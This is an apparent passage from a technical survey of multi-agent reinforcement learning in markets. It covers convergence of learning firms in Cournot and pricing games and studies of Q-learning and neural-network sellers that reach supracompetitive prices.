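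Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent gets its own value network, so the agents can have conflicting aims, as competitors do. The number of possible bid combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. In the tabular auction above, an independent learner needs 30 entries, one for each possible bid. A table covering all three agents' bids needs 27,000, and one for ten agents would need about 590 trillion. A neural network does not store every combination, but it has to learn from a small sample of them.

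Researchers disagree about whether centralised training is worth using. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) uses MADDPG to obtain what it calls "Nash-like" bids. But *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although its central idea is. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which models the effect of low carbon prices on power generation, uses independent learners for its main results because the memory needed for centralised training rises steeply with the number of agents, and the method had no substantial advantage in several benchmarks.

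Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, compared decentralised, centralised and hybrid systems in a simulated local energy market. Their best decentralised agents reached 91.7% of the fully centralised system's coordination score, and the balance between supply and demand varied 31% less than under the hybrid. But those agents saw indicators of the whole system's condition, such as congestion, and their rewards encouraged them to keep the grid in balance, a common goal that rival generators lack.

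An opponent model predicts the rival's actions and leaves the value estimates unchanged. In the example with two actions, A is better than B whenever the rival plays L more than 40% of the time. An agent that knows the payoffs therefore needs only a rough forecast, and ten rounds of H in a row would be enough to make it choose B. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference* (2019) describes a version of this in MADDPG, where each agent learns approximate strategies for the others. This works only if the agent can observe its rivals' actions. The model can also go out of date, since the rival may be changing its behaviour in response to the agent.

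Staggered learning keeps the environment from changing for a while. Arslan and Yüksel divide time into long phases, during which every agent keeps its strategy fixed apart from occasional experiments. Each agent then faces a stationary problem and can learn its best reply with ordinary Q-learning. At the end of a phase, it either switches to that reply or, with some fixed probability, keeps its current strategy.

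This randomness ends the circling in the generator example. If each generator switches with probability one half, there is a 50% chance in each phase that exactly one of them moves, which puts them at an equilibrium. The chance that they have reached an equilibrium after five phases is 97%.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that, with long enough phases and little enough experimentation, this method reaches an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The agents need no information about each other, not even that others exist. This refutes the claim of Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues that centralised estimates are necessary for convergence. However, the proof covers only weakly acyclic games, in which agents can reach an equilibrium from any starting point through some sequence of best replies, one agent at a time. A modeller would have to check that a given market has this property.

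Other methods vary the timing of learning. In *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games* (2025), agents update one by one in a random order while the others keep their policies fixed. A team can easily arrange this, but no one schedules the learning of competing firms. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) keeps the agents' value estimates steady within each stage of learning and lets their strategies change faster. It aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of stability than a Nash equilibrium. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) needs no phases or synchronisation, but its proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium requires an extra assumption about the game's stability.

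A simpler option is to take small steps. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the phase method so that each agent moves its estimates only part of the way towards the newly learned values. The method still converges in weakly acyclic games if the phases are long enough, but the step size changes which equilibrium the agents are likely to reach. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, smaller steps made cooperation more likely for some payoffs and defection more likely for others. A modeller who slows learning only to stabilise it may therefore also change the outcome.

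Many market models combine small steps with phases by using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move a strategy. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) uses independent PPO learners as generating companies that decide which power plants to build in an electricity system based on Italy's. The agents keep their strategies fixed while they collect a batch of experience and then all update, so each batch serves as a phase. In 58 tests of the settings, larger batches gave better results. Among the final candidates, halving the batch from about 35,000 steps was the only change that clearly mattered. The model's results are still not guaranteed to be an equilibrium, and training takes 20 to 40 hours.

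### What a real competitor could know

Anyone who models competing companies faces a dilemma, because centralised training works by giving each agent information that its real counterpart would not have. In MADDPG, the value network takes every agent's observations and bids as input, and Salazar-Peña and colleagues point out that in an energy market those observations include private costs and the state of other people's batteries. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* uses independent learners because generating companies are competitors, rules discourage or forbid sharing strategies, and some auctions never disclose the bids.

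If the modeller only wants to find an equilibrium, the extra information is harmless, because training is then a method of calculation and the trained agents still act on their own observations. But where a market has several equilibria, as the generator duopoly does, the way the agents learn affects which one they reach. Centralised training may then find an equilibrium that real companies, learning from what they can see, would have been unlikely to reach.

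Independent learners are not necessarily a better description of companies. Like companies, they cannot see their rivals' private data, but they also do not account for rivals at all. A generating company's staff know who their competitors are and roughly what those competitors' plants cost to run, and they would expect a response to an aggressive bid. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), which also trains independent learners, cautions against treating the instability that independent learning causes as a faithful picture of how markets adapt. Real markets are also non-stationary, but partly for other reasons. The DDPG bidders' high profits could come from ignoring rivals in a way that no company does.

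The situation is different if the participants really are learning programs. If two generators let DDPG agents learn in the live market, a forecast would have to include the agents' mistakes, because customers would pay the resulting prices whether or not they were an equilibrium. A company that trained its program in a simulator could legitimately use centralised training, because it would see every bid its simulated rivals made. But in the real market, its program would meet others that had trained against different simulated rivals.

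Modellers can imitate that meeting by mixing agents from separate training runs. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* did this in a league where each simulated company received its networks from a randomly chosen run. The paper used the league to rank the training settings by how much their agents earned. The same procedure could show how much prices change when agents face rivals they have never trained with.

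## When do learning agents settle, and on what?

In the earlier examples, some generators settled on an equilibrium, though chance determined which one. Some settled on bids that they could still have improved, and others could switch back and forth forever. The three separate questions are therefore whether the agents stop changing, whether they stop at an equilibrium, and, if so, which one.

### Two, three and four firms

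Whether play settles can depend on the number of firms. Suppose firms compete on quantity, the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10. If a firm's rivals make R units in total, its best output is (90 − R)/2. With n firms, each makes 90/(n + 1) units in the Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose every firm starts at 20 units and, in each round, produces the best reply to what the others produced in the previous round.

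| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 31.25 | 25 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 20 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 30.3 | 25 | 2.8 |
| Equilibrium | 30 | 22.5 | 18 |

Two firms converge on an output of 30 units each, three alternate between 20 and 25 units indefinitely, and four move further from equilibrium each round. Economists associate this result with Theocharis, who published it in 1960, but Puu's *On the Stability of Cournot Equilibrium when the Number of Competitors Increases* (2008) traces the argument to a 1939 work by Palander.

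The cause is overshooting. For each extra unit a rival makes, a firm cuts its own output by half a unit. If all n firms are off by the same amount, each round multiplies the error by −(n − 1)/2, which is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. Differences between firms halve every round, so their outputs become more alike even while the total swings.

With four firms, the swings in output stop growing in round 7, when output hits zero. After that, all four firms alternate between producing 45 units each and producing none. The price formula gives −80 when they produce and 100 when they don't. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that simultaneous best replies in this kind of market always end in either a Nash equilibrium or a two-round cycle, even if the firms' costs differ.

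Puu objects to the set-up because a firm with a constant unit cost can grow without limit. Adding firms to this model therefore adds more large firms, whereas economists usually want to compare a few large firms with many small ones. When Puu gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, the instability goes away.

Firms can also avoid overshooting by moving more cautiously. Suppose each firm moves only a fraction k of the way from its current output to its best reply. Each round then multiplies the shared error by

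1 − k(n + 1)/2

and the error shrinks if k is below 4/(n + 1). For four firms the limit is 0.8. At k = 0.5, they go from 20 to 17.5, 18.125 and 17.97, and soon reach 18. Ten firms would need a k below about 0.36. A learning rate has much the same effect, so a simulated market may look stable or unstable because of a setting unrelated to its costs or demand.

### Markets in which learning converges

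Four firms also reach the equilibrium if they take turns. If each starts at 20, the first cuts its output to 15, the second chooses 17.5, the third 18.75 and the fourth 19.4, and further turns bring them all to 18. Liu and colleagues explain that this works because the market is a potential game.

In a potential game, one function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a firm's profit whenever only that firm changes its action. Here, the potential is 90 times total output, minus the square of each firm's output, minus the product of each pair of outputs. Every profitable move by one firm raises the potential, so where the potential is highest, no firm can gain by changing its output alone, and that point is a Nash equilibrium.

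At 20 units each, the potential is 3,200. If one firm cuts its output to 15, its profit rises from 200 to 225 and the potential rises to 3,225. If all four cut to 15 at once, the potential falls to 3,150. Theocharis's four firms diverge even though they are playing a potential game, so claims that learning converges in potential games need a condition on how the agents move, such as taking turns or taking small enough steps.

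*Agentic Markets*, a survey of learning dynamics by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), gives strategic complements as another condition for convergence. Actions are strategic complements if a higher action by one player makes a higher action more worthwhile for the others. Prices are often strategic complements. In the two-seller market with logit demand, a seller's best price rises with its rival's, so replies don't overshoot. If both sellers start at the monopoly price of 1.925 and repeatedly give the best reply, their prices fall to 1.662, 1.555, 1.508, 1.488 and 1.479, approaching the Nash price of 1.473. But a market with strategic complements can have several equilibria, and then the general guarantee is only that play ends up between the lowest and the highest.

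These guarantees apply to sellers who think only about the current round. They do not carry over to sellers who remember past prices and care about future profits, because those sellers are playing a different game.

A more direct condition is that best replies form a contraction, meaning that when all agents reply at once, their distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion. Two firms in Theocharis's market meet this condition because their error halves each round, but three firms do not. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) uses this condition to prove that firms can reach the equilibrium without knowing they have competitors.

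In their main example, firms choose quantities and the price adjusts gradually to total output. Each firm fits a regression that predicts the next price from the current price and its own output. It works out the best strategy for that estimated market, follows it with some random variation for a long phase, and then refits the regression using only data from that phase. The regression is wrong because it leaves out the firm's rivals, but their outputs depend on the price, so the coefficients reflect their effect. The firm therefore ends up calculating an approximate best reply to its rivals without knowing about them.

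Under the contraction condition and some technical assumptions, the firms' strategies converge to the equilibrium they would play if they knew everything. This is a better result for independent learners than the experiments with Q-tables and DDPG suggest, and learning in long phases and discarding old data probably helps. When Chu and colleagues simulated a market with an unstable equilibrium, the strategies kept oscillating.

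But convergence is slow. With the standard amount of exploration and a stable enough equilibrium, the error falls as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The main simulations ran for about 720 million rounds. Both firms earned less than their equilibrium profits during the transition, and when prices were slow to adjust, the combined gain to firms and buyers was also lower. Publishing the firms' total output made convergence about six times faster in that market.

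*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) studies firms whose pricing programs are certain to reach the competitive price whatever their learning rates. The firms still have a reason to choose those rates strategically, because the rates affect how much each firm earns before prices reach that level. If that takes years, the final price alone is a poor guide to what customers pay.

### Settling somewhere other than the Nash equilibrium

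Learners can also converge reliably to a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium of the market. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) examines sellers who estimate demand from their own price experiments and may ignore the prices of competitors they cannot observe. The point they converge to depends on whether their experiments are correlated.

The two-seller market shows why. If both sellers happen to test high prices at the same time, each sees few buyers leave, because the rival has become expensive too. Each seller then underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. Let r be the average change in the rival's test price when the seller's own test price rises by 1. The sellers stop adjusting when

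p − c = μ/(1 − q₁ − r × q₂)

If the experiments are unrelated, r is 0 and the price is the Nash price of 1.473. At r = 0.5 the price is about 1.71. At r = 1 the formula becomes the monopoly condition, and both sellers charge 1.925. Neither seller sees a reason in its data to change its price, although undercutting 1.925 would raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. Economists call such a point a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller acts as if its rival's price will move with its own.

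### What no-regret learning guarantees

Much of the theory asks less of the agents than a best reply. An agent's regret after T rounds is the profit it would have earned from the best single fixed action, minus the profit it actually earned:

R(T) = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

Here uₜ(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent took. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret, R(T)/T, goes to zero however the payoffs change.

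Always choosing the action with the best record so far does not guarantee low regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example with two actions in which the leading action always fails in the next round. The agent earns nothing, although either action, played throughout, would have succeeded about half the time. The agent can avoid this by randomising. The exponential weights algorithm plays every action with some probability, which grows with the action's past payoffs. If an agent has 15 prices to choose from and can see what each would have earned, and profits lie between 0 and 1, its expected average regret after 100,000 rounds is at most about 0.01.

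If every agent has vanishing regret, the distribution of their joint play over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions from which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to the distribution. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but so are many other distributions, some of which include plainly bad choices.

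A small change to the generator duopoly produces one. Each generator can still bid 40 or 100, with the same profits as before, but it can now also withdraw its plant and earn nothing. If its rival withdraws, a generator sells its full 50 units at its own bid, earning 1,000 if it bids 40 and 4,000 if it bids 100. Withdrawing is a dominated strategy, since bidding 100 earns more whatever the rival does.

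Suppose that in 45% of rounds generator 1 bids 40 and generator 2 bids 100, in another 45% they swap bids, and in the remaining 10% both withdraw.

| What generator 1 does | Its average profit |
|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 2,520 |
| Always bids 100 | 2,380 |
| Always bids 40 | 2,215 |
| Always withdraws | 0 |

No fixed action beats following the pattern, so it is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both generators give up their profits in a tenth of all rounds. The test compares the pattern only with taking the same action every round. Always bidding 100, for example, would avoid the withdrawals but reduce the generator's profit in the rounds where it bids 40 against 100.

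Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much the agent would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurred. Here, replacing each withdrawal with a bid of 100 would raise the average profit to 2,920. Hartline explains that agents with vanishing swap regret approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria, which contains no strictly dominated strategies.

Both results describe the record of play over time, and the agents may keep changing their actions for ever. On the play itself, Bichler and colleagues cite Giannou and others, who found that under no-regret learning in games with finitely many actions, a Nash equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play, with high probability, if and only if it is strict. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. A market whose only equilibrium requires sellers to randomise their prices has no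 strict equilibrium, so a modeller should not expect no-regret learners to settle on that equilibrium.

### Why no general guarantee exists

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that no learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, at least under a demanding definition of success. Economists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of learning rules, often hoping that one would do this.

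Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the theorem relies on strong assumptions. Its counterexample is a game with three actions per player whose payoffs contain exact coincidences, which almost no game has. The theorem also requires the rule to approach a whole connected group of equilibria uniformly. Without these assumptions, some rules always work. The simplest is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But agents must calculate the equilibrium before they can start, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every game.

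Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always reaches a Nash equilibrium has a similar flaw. If they are right, any such rule with steps that are quick to compute would also let computers find Nash equilibria quickly in general, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. They prove the conjecture for two families of rules and argue that the usual methods of proof are unlikely to settle the general case.

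These results cover all games, but a modeller studies only one market. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that with more than three players, no simple rule reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomises in every game that has one. Yet when there are many players with few actions each, a simple rule does reach one in all but a tiny fraction of such games. Under this rule, players give their best reply with some probability and otherwise repeat their last action, much as in Arslan and Yüksel's phases. However, a market with three sellers and fifteen prices has few players and many actions, and real markets are not a random sample of all games.

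Firms using other learning rules may not settle at all. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, prove that firms competing on quantity can behave chaotically, even with two identical firms and one product. Each firm follows its profit gradient, which means it raises output when producing a little more would increase its profit and lowers output when producing a little less would.

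Suppose two firms sell to buyers who always spend a total of 1, so the price is 1 divided by total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. In equilibrium each firm makes 0.25 units. If both firms make x, each makes x + η(1/(4x) − 1) in the next round, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, firms that start at 0.30 settle at 0.25. With η = 0.9, firms that start at 0.300 alternate between 0.15 and 0.75 for ever, while firms that start at 0.301 make 0.149, 0.764, 0.158, 0.680, 0.111, 1.239, 0.521, 0.053 and then 3.41 units. In that ninth round they make more than twenty times as much as the firms that started at 0.300.

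Cheung and colleagues show that the step size at which chaos can appear falls roughly in proportion to the number of firms. They also offer a stable alternative, in which each firm ignores its influence on the price and spends its sales revenue from the last round on production. In this example, the two firms would reach a total output of 1 after one round. The price would then equal the unit cost, leaving neither firm a profit, whereas the price at the Nash equilibrium is 2. The stable rule leads close to the Nash equilibrium only if each firm is small compared with the market.

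### Prices that settle into a cycle

A market can also settle into a repeating cycle of prices. In an Edgeworth cycle, named after the economist Francis Edgeworth, sellers undercut each other a little at a time until further cuts aren't worth making. One of them then returns to a high price, and the undercutting starts again. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that such a cycle can be an equilibrium when two sellers of the same product take turns setting prices.

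*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) put Q-learning agents into that model. Production costs nothing, prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheaper seller serves all the demand, which is 1 minus its price. Two sellers who share the market at the monopoly price of 0.5 each earn 0.125 per period.

Klein's competitive benchmark is a price cycle. With seven possible prices, the two sellers take turns lowering the price by 1/6, from 4/6 to 0, and then one of them returns to 4/6. Each price lasts two periods and buyers pay the lower of the sellers' current prices, so they pay 0, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 over the cycle. Each seller earns about 0.061 per period on average.

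When agents could choose among seven prices, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs ended in a Nash equilibrium with a constant price, 241 of them at a price of 0.5. Most of the others ended in price cycles. With 25 prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium, and cycles became the usual outcome. Average profits stayed above the benchmark.

These cycles differ from Maskin and Tirole's. Raising the price first is costly, so each seller would rather the other did it, and in the theoretical equilibrium they randomise whether to raise it. A Q-learning agent that has stopped exploring always takes its highest-valued action, so the same seller raised the price every time. The other seller took advantage of this and was usually playing its best reply. The pattern was stable but generally not an equilibrium, because the seller that raised the price could have done better.

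Agents of this type always end up in a repeating pattern. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, once both sellers have stopped learning and exploring, their next prices depend only on their last ones. There are 225 possible pairs of prices, so some pair must recur within 225 rounds, and the prices repeat from then on. The pattern may be a constant price, which is a cycle of length one, or a longer cycle. Checking only whether the strategies have stopped changing does not show which.

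### Many equilibria

Even if the agents reach an equilibrium, we may learn little about the price from that, because a repeated market has so many equilibria. Of the 15 prices available to the Q-learning sellers in the two-seller market, trigger strategies could sustain any of the 13 from 1.51 to 1.97 at a discount factor of 0.95. Sellers could also charge different prices from each other or follow a cycle of prices, which adds many more equilibria. Two programs that converge to an equilibrium of the repeated game could therefore be charging anything from nearly competitive prices to slightly more than the monopoly price.

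The outcome then depends largely on the learning process. With demand, costs and market rules unchanged, Klein's sellers consistently learned the one-round equilibrium when their discount factor was low. Higher discount factors raised profits, but the sellers reached an equilibrium less often, and at values very close to 1 they failed to learn properly.

Some quantities are still predictable. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) studies firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. Entering pays more than staying out when there are fewer entrants than the market's capacity, and less when there are more. With ten firms and a capacity of four, any outcome with three or four entrants is an equilibrium, which gives 330 possible sets of entrants.

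Bou Dagher and colleagues analyse an approximation of reinforcement learning in this game. The average number of entrants approaches the equilibrium range fairly quickly. Much later, the firms split into some that almost always enter and others that almost never do, as in earlier experiments. A simulation that stopped early could therefore predict how many firms would enter but not which ones. A longer simulation would show which firms enter, but if the firms were identical, another run could produce different entrants.

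## Do independently trained sellers learn to charge high prices?

Patient sellers in a repeated market can sustain almost any price from the Nash price to the monopoly price, so theory alone does not predict what learning agents will charge. Researchers have had to run these agents and record where prices end up.

### Firms that choose quantities

Waltman and Kaymak ran an early experiment of this kind. In their market the price is 40 minus total output, each unit costs 4 to make, and a firm can make any whole number of units from 0 to 40. Two to six Q-learning firms play for a million rounds, choosing almost at random at first and hardly ever at random by the end. Waltman and Kaymak ran each setting 100 times and averaged the results over the last 100 rounds.

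In the basic version the firms have no memory. Each has one value for each output level and cannot react to what a rival did last round. They still learned to hold output down. At a learning rate of 0.5, the results were:

| Firms | Nash price | Learned price | Monopoly price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 22 | 74% |
| 3 | 13.0 | 18.5 | 22 | 80% |
| 4 | 11.2 | 17.9 | 22 | 81% |
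| 6 | 9.1 | 17.4 | 22 | 83% |

The profit gain rises with the number of firms, but only because the Nash price falls faster than the learned price. Memory made little difference. Two firms that remembered the last round and cared about future profits had a profit gain of 83%, and six such firms had a gain of 79%.

The learning rate mattered much more. At 0.05, the profit gain was only about a third with either two or six firms. A theorem that Waltman and Kaymak prove for a simpler case may explain why. Suppose two firms without memory choose only between the Nash output of 12 units and a lower output of 10. If the learning rate is above 0.2 and the starting values are within a certain range, the firms produce the lower output nearly all the time as experimentation fades. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for learning rates below 0.2.

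The result also depends on how the firms experiment. In this model, a firm rarely tries an option that looks much worse than its best one. When the firms instead experimented with a fixed probability, they typically produced the Nash output most of the time.

### Sellers that choose prices

Calvano and colleagues used the two-seller market with logit demand, where each seller has 15 possible prices and remembers one round. They combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 speeds at which exploration fades, and ran each of the 10,000 combinations 1,000 times. Random choices alone visit each cell of a seller's table about four times when exploration fades fastest and about 450 times when it fades slowest.

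A run ended when both sellers' preferred prices in each of the 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all runs met the first condition, after about 400,000 rounds when the sellers explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% everywhere on this grid. If both sellers charged the same constant price, a 70% gain would mean a price of about 1.70 and a 90% gain a price of about 1.80, for a collusion index of 0.50 to 0.72. The sellers therefore earned most of the extra profit a monopolist would get, at prices well below the monopoly price of 1.925.

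In the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, with a learning rate of 0.15, the average gain was 85%. By the end of the runs, both sellers charged the same constant price in 28% of cases and different constant prices in 37%. In another 24% they alternated between two pairs of prices, and in 12% they went through longer cycles, which were the least profitable, with a gain of 79%. In about half of all runs, each seller was playing its best reply to the other. Averaged over all runs, switching to the best reply would have raised a seller's profit by only 0.2%.

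The same programs priced nearly competitively when high prices could not be an equilibrium. The profit gain was 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, and it was also small when the sellers had no memory. Part of this small gain arises because the sellers had to choose from a fixed list of prices. The Nash price of 1.473 lies between two allowed prices, 1.466 and 1.505, and two sellers who both settled on 1.505 would have a profit gain of 12%.

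Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original Fortran program into Python and again found profit gains of 70% to 90%, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the high prices. Because the replication uses the same learning rule in the same market, it does not show whether sellers with other learning rules or in other markets would behave similarly.

### More sellers, unequal costs and random demand

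Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time, keeping the learning settings fixed.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Small random changes in demand | 80% |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70% |
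| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Buyers see the products as identical | above 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

The gain drops with more sellers partly because learning gets harder. A third seller increases each table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to about 760,000, while total exploration stays the same. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, the gain for three sellers rose to about 75%.

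Economists usually expect unequal costs to make high prices harder to sustain, because the sellers have to settle on relative prices as well as the general level. The programs did settle on prices, but those prices gave the higher-cost seller a disproportionate share of the extra profit. Maximizing joint profit would have required moving sales to the lower-cost seller.

High prices fell the most when one seller repeatedly entered and left the market. It stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds at a time on average. The sellers were playing best replies to each other in fewer than 10% of these runs.

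The starting values in the tables also mattered. The gain was at least 70% with all of them, but it came close to the full monopoly profit when every cell started with a very high value and the sellers never chose at random. Each price they tried then did worse than its starting value, so they moved on to the next one and explored systematically.

### Does the learning take too long to matter?

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object that the profit gain measures only the end of a run, while a firm cares about its profits from the beginning. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of the present value of all its profits. During those 165 rounds the sellers are still exploring and on average make fewer than one deliberate price choice. They reach high prices hundreds of thousands of rounds later.

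The sellers' profits in the early rounds depend on which prices the modeller allows. Two sellers who pick at random from the 15 prices earn 0.280 each on average, because most of those prices are above the Nash price. That is a profit gain of 50% without any learning. If the prices were centred on the Nash price, random choices would earn each seller only 0.172, less than the Nash profit of 0.223.

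The argument about round 165 is weaker if the discount factor of 0.95 is only a setting in the program and doesn't reflect how the firm values future profits. If the firm changes its price every minute, a typical run settles after roughly 590 days. A firm that discounts money at 5% a year would still value profits that far away at more than 90% of their face value. But it could not simply set the program's discount factor to match its own, because Q-learning works badly when the factor is very close to 1. Den Boer and colleagues found that the profit gain fell in that case, and fell further when they centred the prices on the Nash price.

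A simplified model with only two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price, helps explain why learning is slow. While the rival still chooses mostly at random, its next price hardly depends on what the seller does, so the seller has no reason to keep its own price high. At a discount factor of 0.95, strategies that keep both sellers at the monopoly price become an equilibrium only once sellers choose at random less than about 52% of the time. For strategies that also restore the high price after a price cut, the threshold is 29%. Even then, both sellers have to try the high price at about the same time, and often enough to change their tables.

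Sellers reach high prices much less often when their exploration fades faster. At den Boer and colleagues' standard rate of fading, 46% of runs reached one of these high-price equilibria. When exploration faded ten times as fast, 16% did, and when it faded a hundred times as fast, 1% did.

### Who chooses the algorithm?

In most of these simulations, both sellers use the same program with the same settings and start learning in the same round. The later version of *Artificial Collusion*, in *Management Science*, argues that such close synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. Firms would also have to keep using Q-learning, even though the first alternative pricing rule in the comparison earned more against a Q-learning seller.

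This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues' finding that no opponent could gain much by exploiting their trained sellers. But they tested sellers that had finished learning and left open whether a rival could exploit a program while it learns. Den Boer and colleagues judge a program by what it earns over the whole period.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each designer chooses a learning rate, a fixed exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning seller. The sellers then compete for 40,000 rounds, and each designer's payoff is its seller's average profit over all rounds, including those spent learning. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. Demand is 6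 minus the lower price, so the monopoly price is 3, while undercutting should bring the price down to 1 or 0.

Each designer chooses among ten values for each of three settings, so there are 1,000 choices per designer and a million possible pairs. Carissimo and colleagues simulated every pair 40 times and found exactly one Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, both designers choose the same settings, and prices fluctuate and are only slightly above the competitive level.

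Some pairs of settings led to much higher prices, but in each of them at least one designer could have earned more by changing its own settings. Among the pairs in which neither designer could do better without making the other worse off, those with very high prices all used different settings for the two sellers. High prices in this game therefore require designers to choose their settings jointly, but the two programs don't have to be identical.

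The designers had to pick one exploration rate and keep it for all 40,000 rounds. They could choose zero, but not a rate that faded gradually, which Calvano and colleagues used. The search therefore does not show whether designers would choose the settings that produced an 85% gain.

### Neural networks instead of tables

A Q-table treats neighbouring prices as unrelated, so what a seller learns about a price of 1.70 has no effect on its estimate for 1.74. Neural networks generalise between similar prices, and Calvano and colleagues suggested that sellers that use them might reach high prices sooner.

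*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares Q-tables with two methods based on neural networks. PPO learns in small steps, and the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a network. The sellers competed in three markets: one where the cheapest seller takes every buyer, one where sellers also have limited capacity, and the logit market.

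The Q-table sellers tended to end at higher prices, while sellers with neural networks generally ended nearer the Nash price. The Q-table sellers' results changed considerably with what they could observe, and a Q-table seller with a higher learning rate than its rival consistently earned more. When Deng and colleagues matched network sellers with Q-table sellers that had already finished training, the network sellers soon earned more. Supracompetitive prices were less likely when a PPO seller competed with a DQN seller.

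*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) finds that sellers learn faster but reach only moderately high prices. The market is the same logit duopoly, but sellers can charge any price within the range. They use soft actor-critic, a two-network method like DDPG. Its pricing network produces a probability distribution over prices, and the method rewards it for keeping some randomness, so it can explore more in situations it has learned less about. The sellers maximise their average profit, so they need no discount factor.

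Over 100 runs of 50,000 rounds each, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. It exceeded 50% in only about one run in ten. If prices changed every hour, 50,000 rounds would take nearly six years, and the 850,000 rounds that a typical Q-table run needed would take about a century.

The average gain is lower than random pricing would produce. Frick puts the gain from random prices at 40%, and den Boer and colleagues' figures for the 15-price list imply about 50%. But the sellers' prices were not high by accident, since they first fell towards the Nash level and then climbed. Undercutting a rival for one round also lost a seller money in 36% of the tests, and in most of the others it gained the seller less than 1%.

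Frick also reports in a footnote that PPO sellers passed a profit gain of 80% in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever their rival did, which would leave them open to undercutting. Deng and colleagues found that PPO sellers generally ended near the Nash price. Both studies include logit demand, so the market alone cannot explain the disagreement. The difference could come from the settings, the prices on offer or the length of training.

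### Meeting a rival from a different training run

A firm that trains its program in a simulator will later face an unfamiliar rival. Calvano and colleagues simulated this by pairing trained sellers with new rivals and letting them continue to learn without random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a seller had learned applied only to its old rival. The gain then recovered almost to its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

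Firms might prepare for that meeting by choosing programs that do well against programs they weren't trained with. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) model this choice in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They train many sellers in advance and sort them by how well they keep prices high with their training partners and how well they do against a rival that plays the best reply to them. Each player in the game then picks a type of trained seller and a rule for updating it over a limited number of rounds. The sellers use Q-learning, a large language model or UCB, a method that favours prices with good results or few trials.

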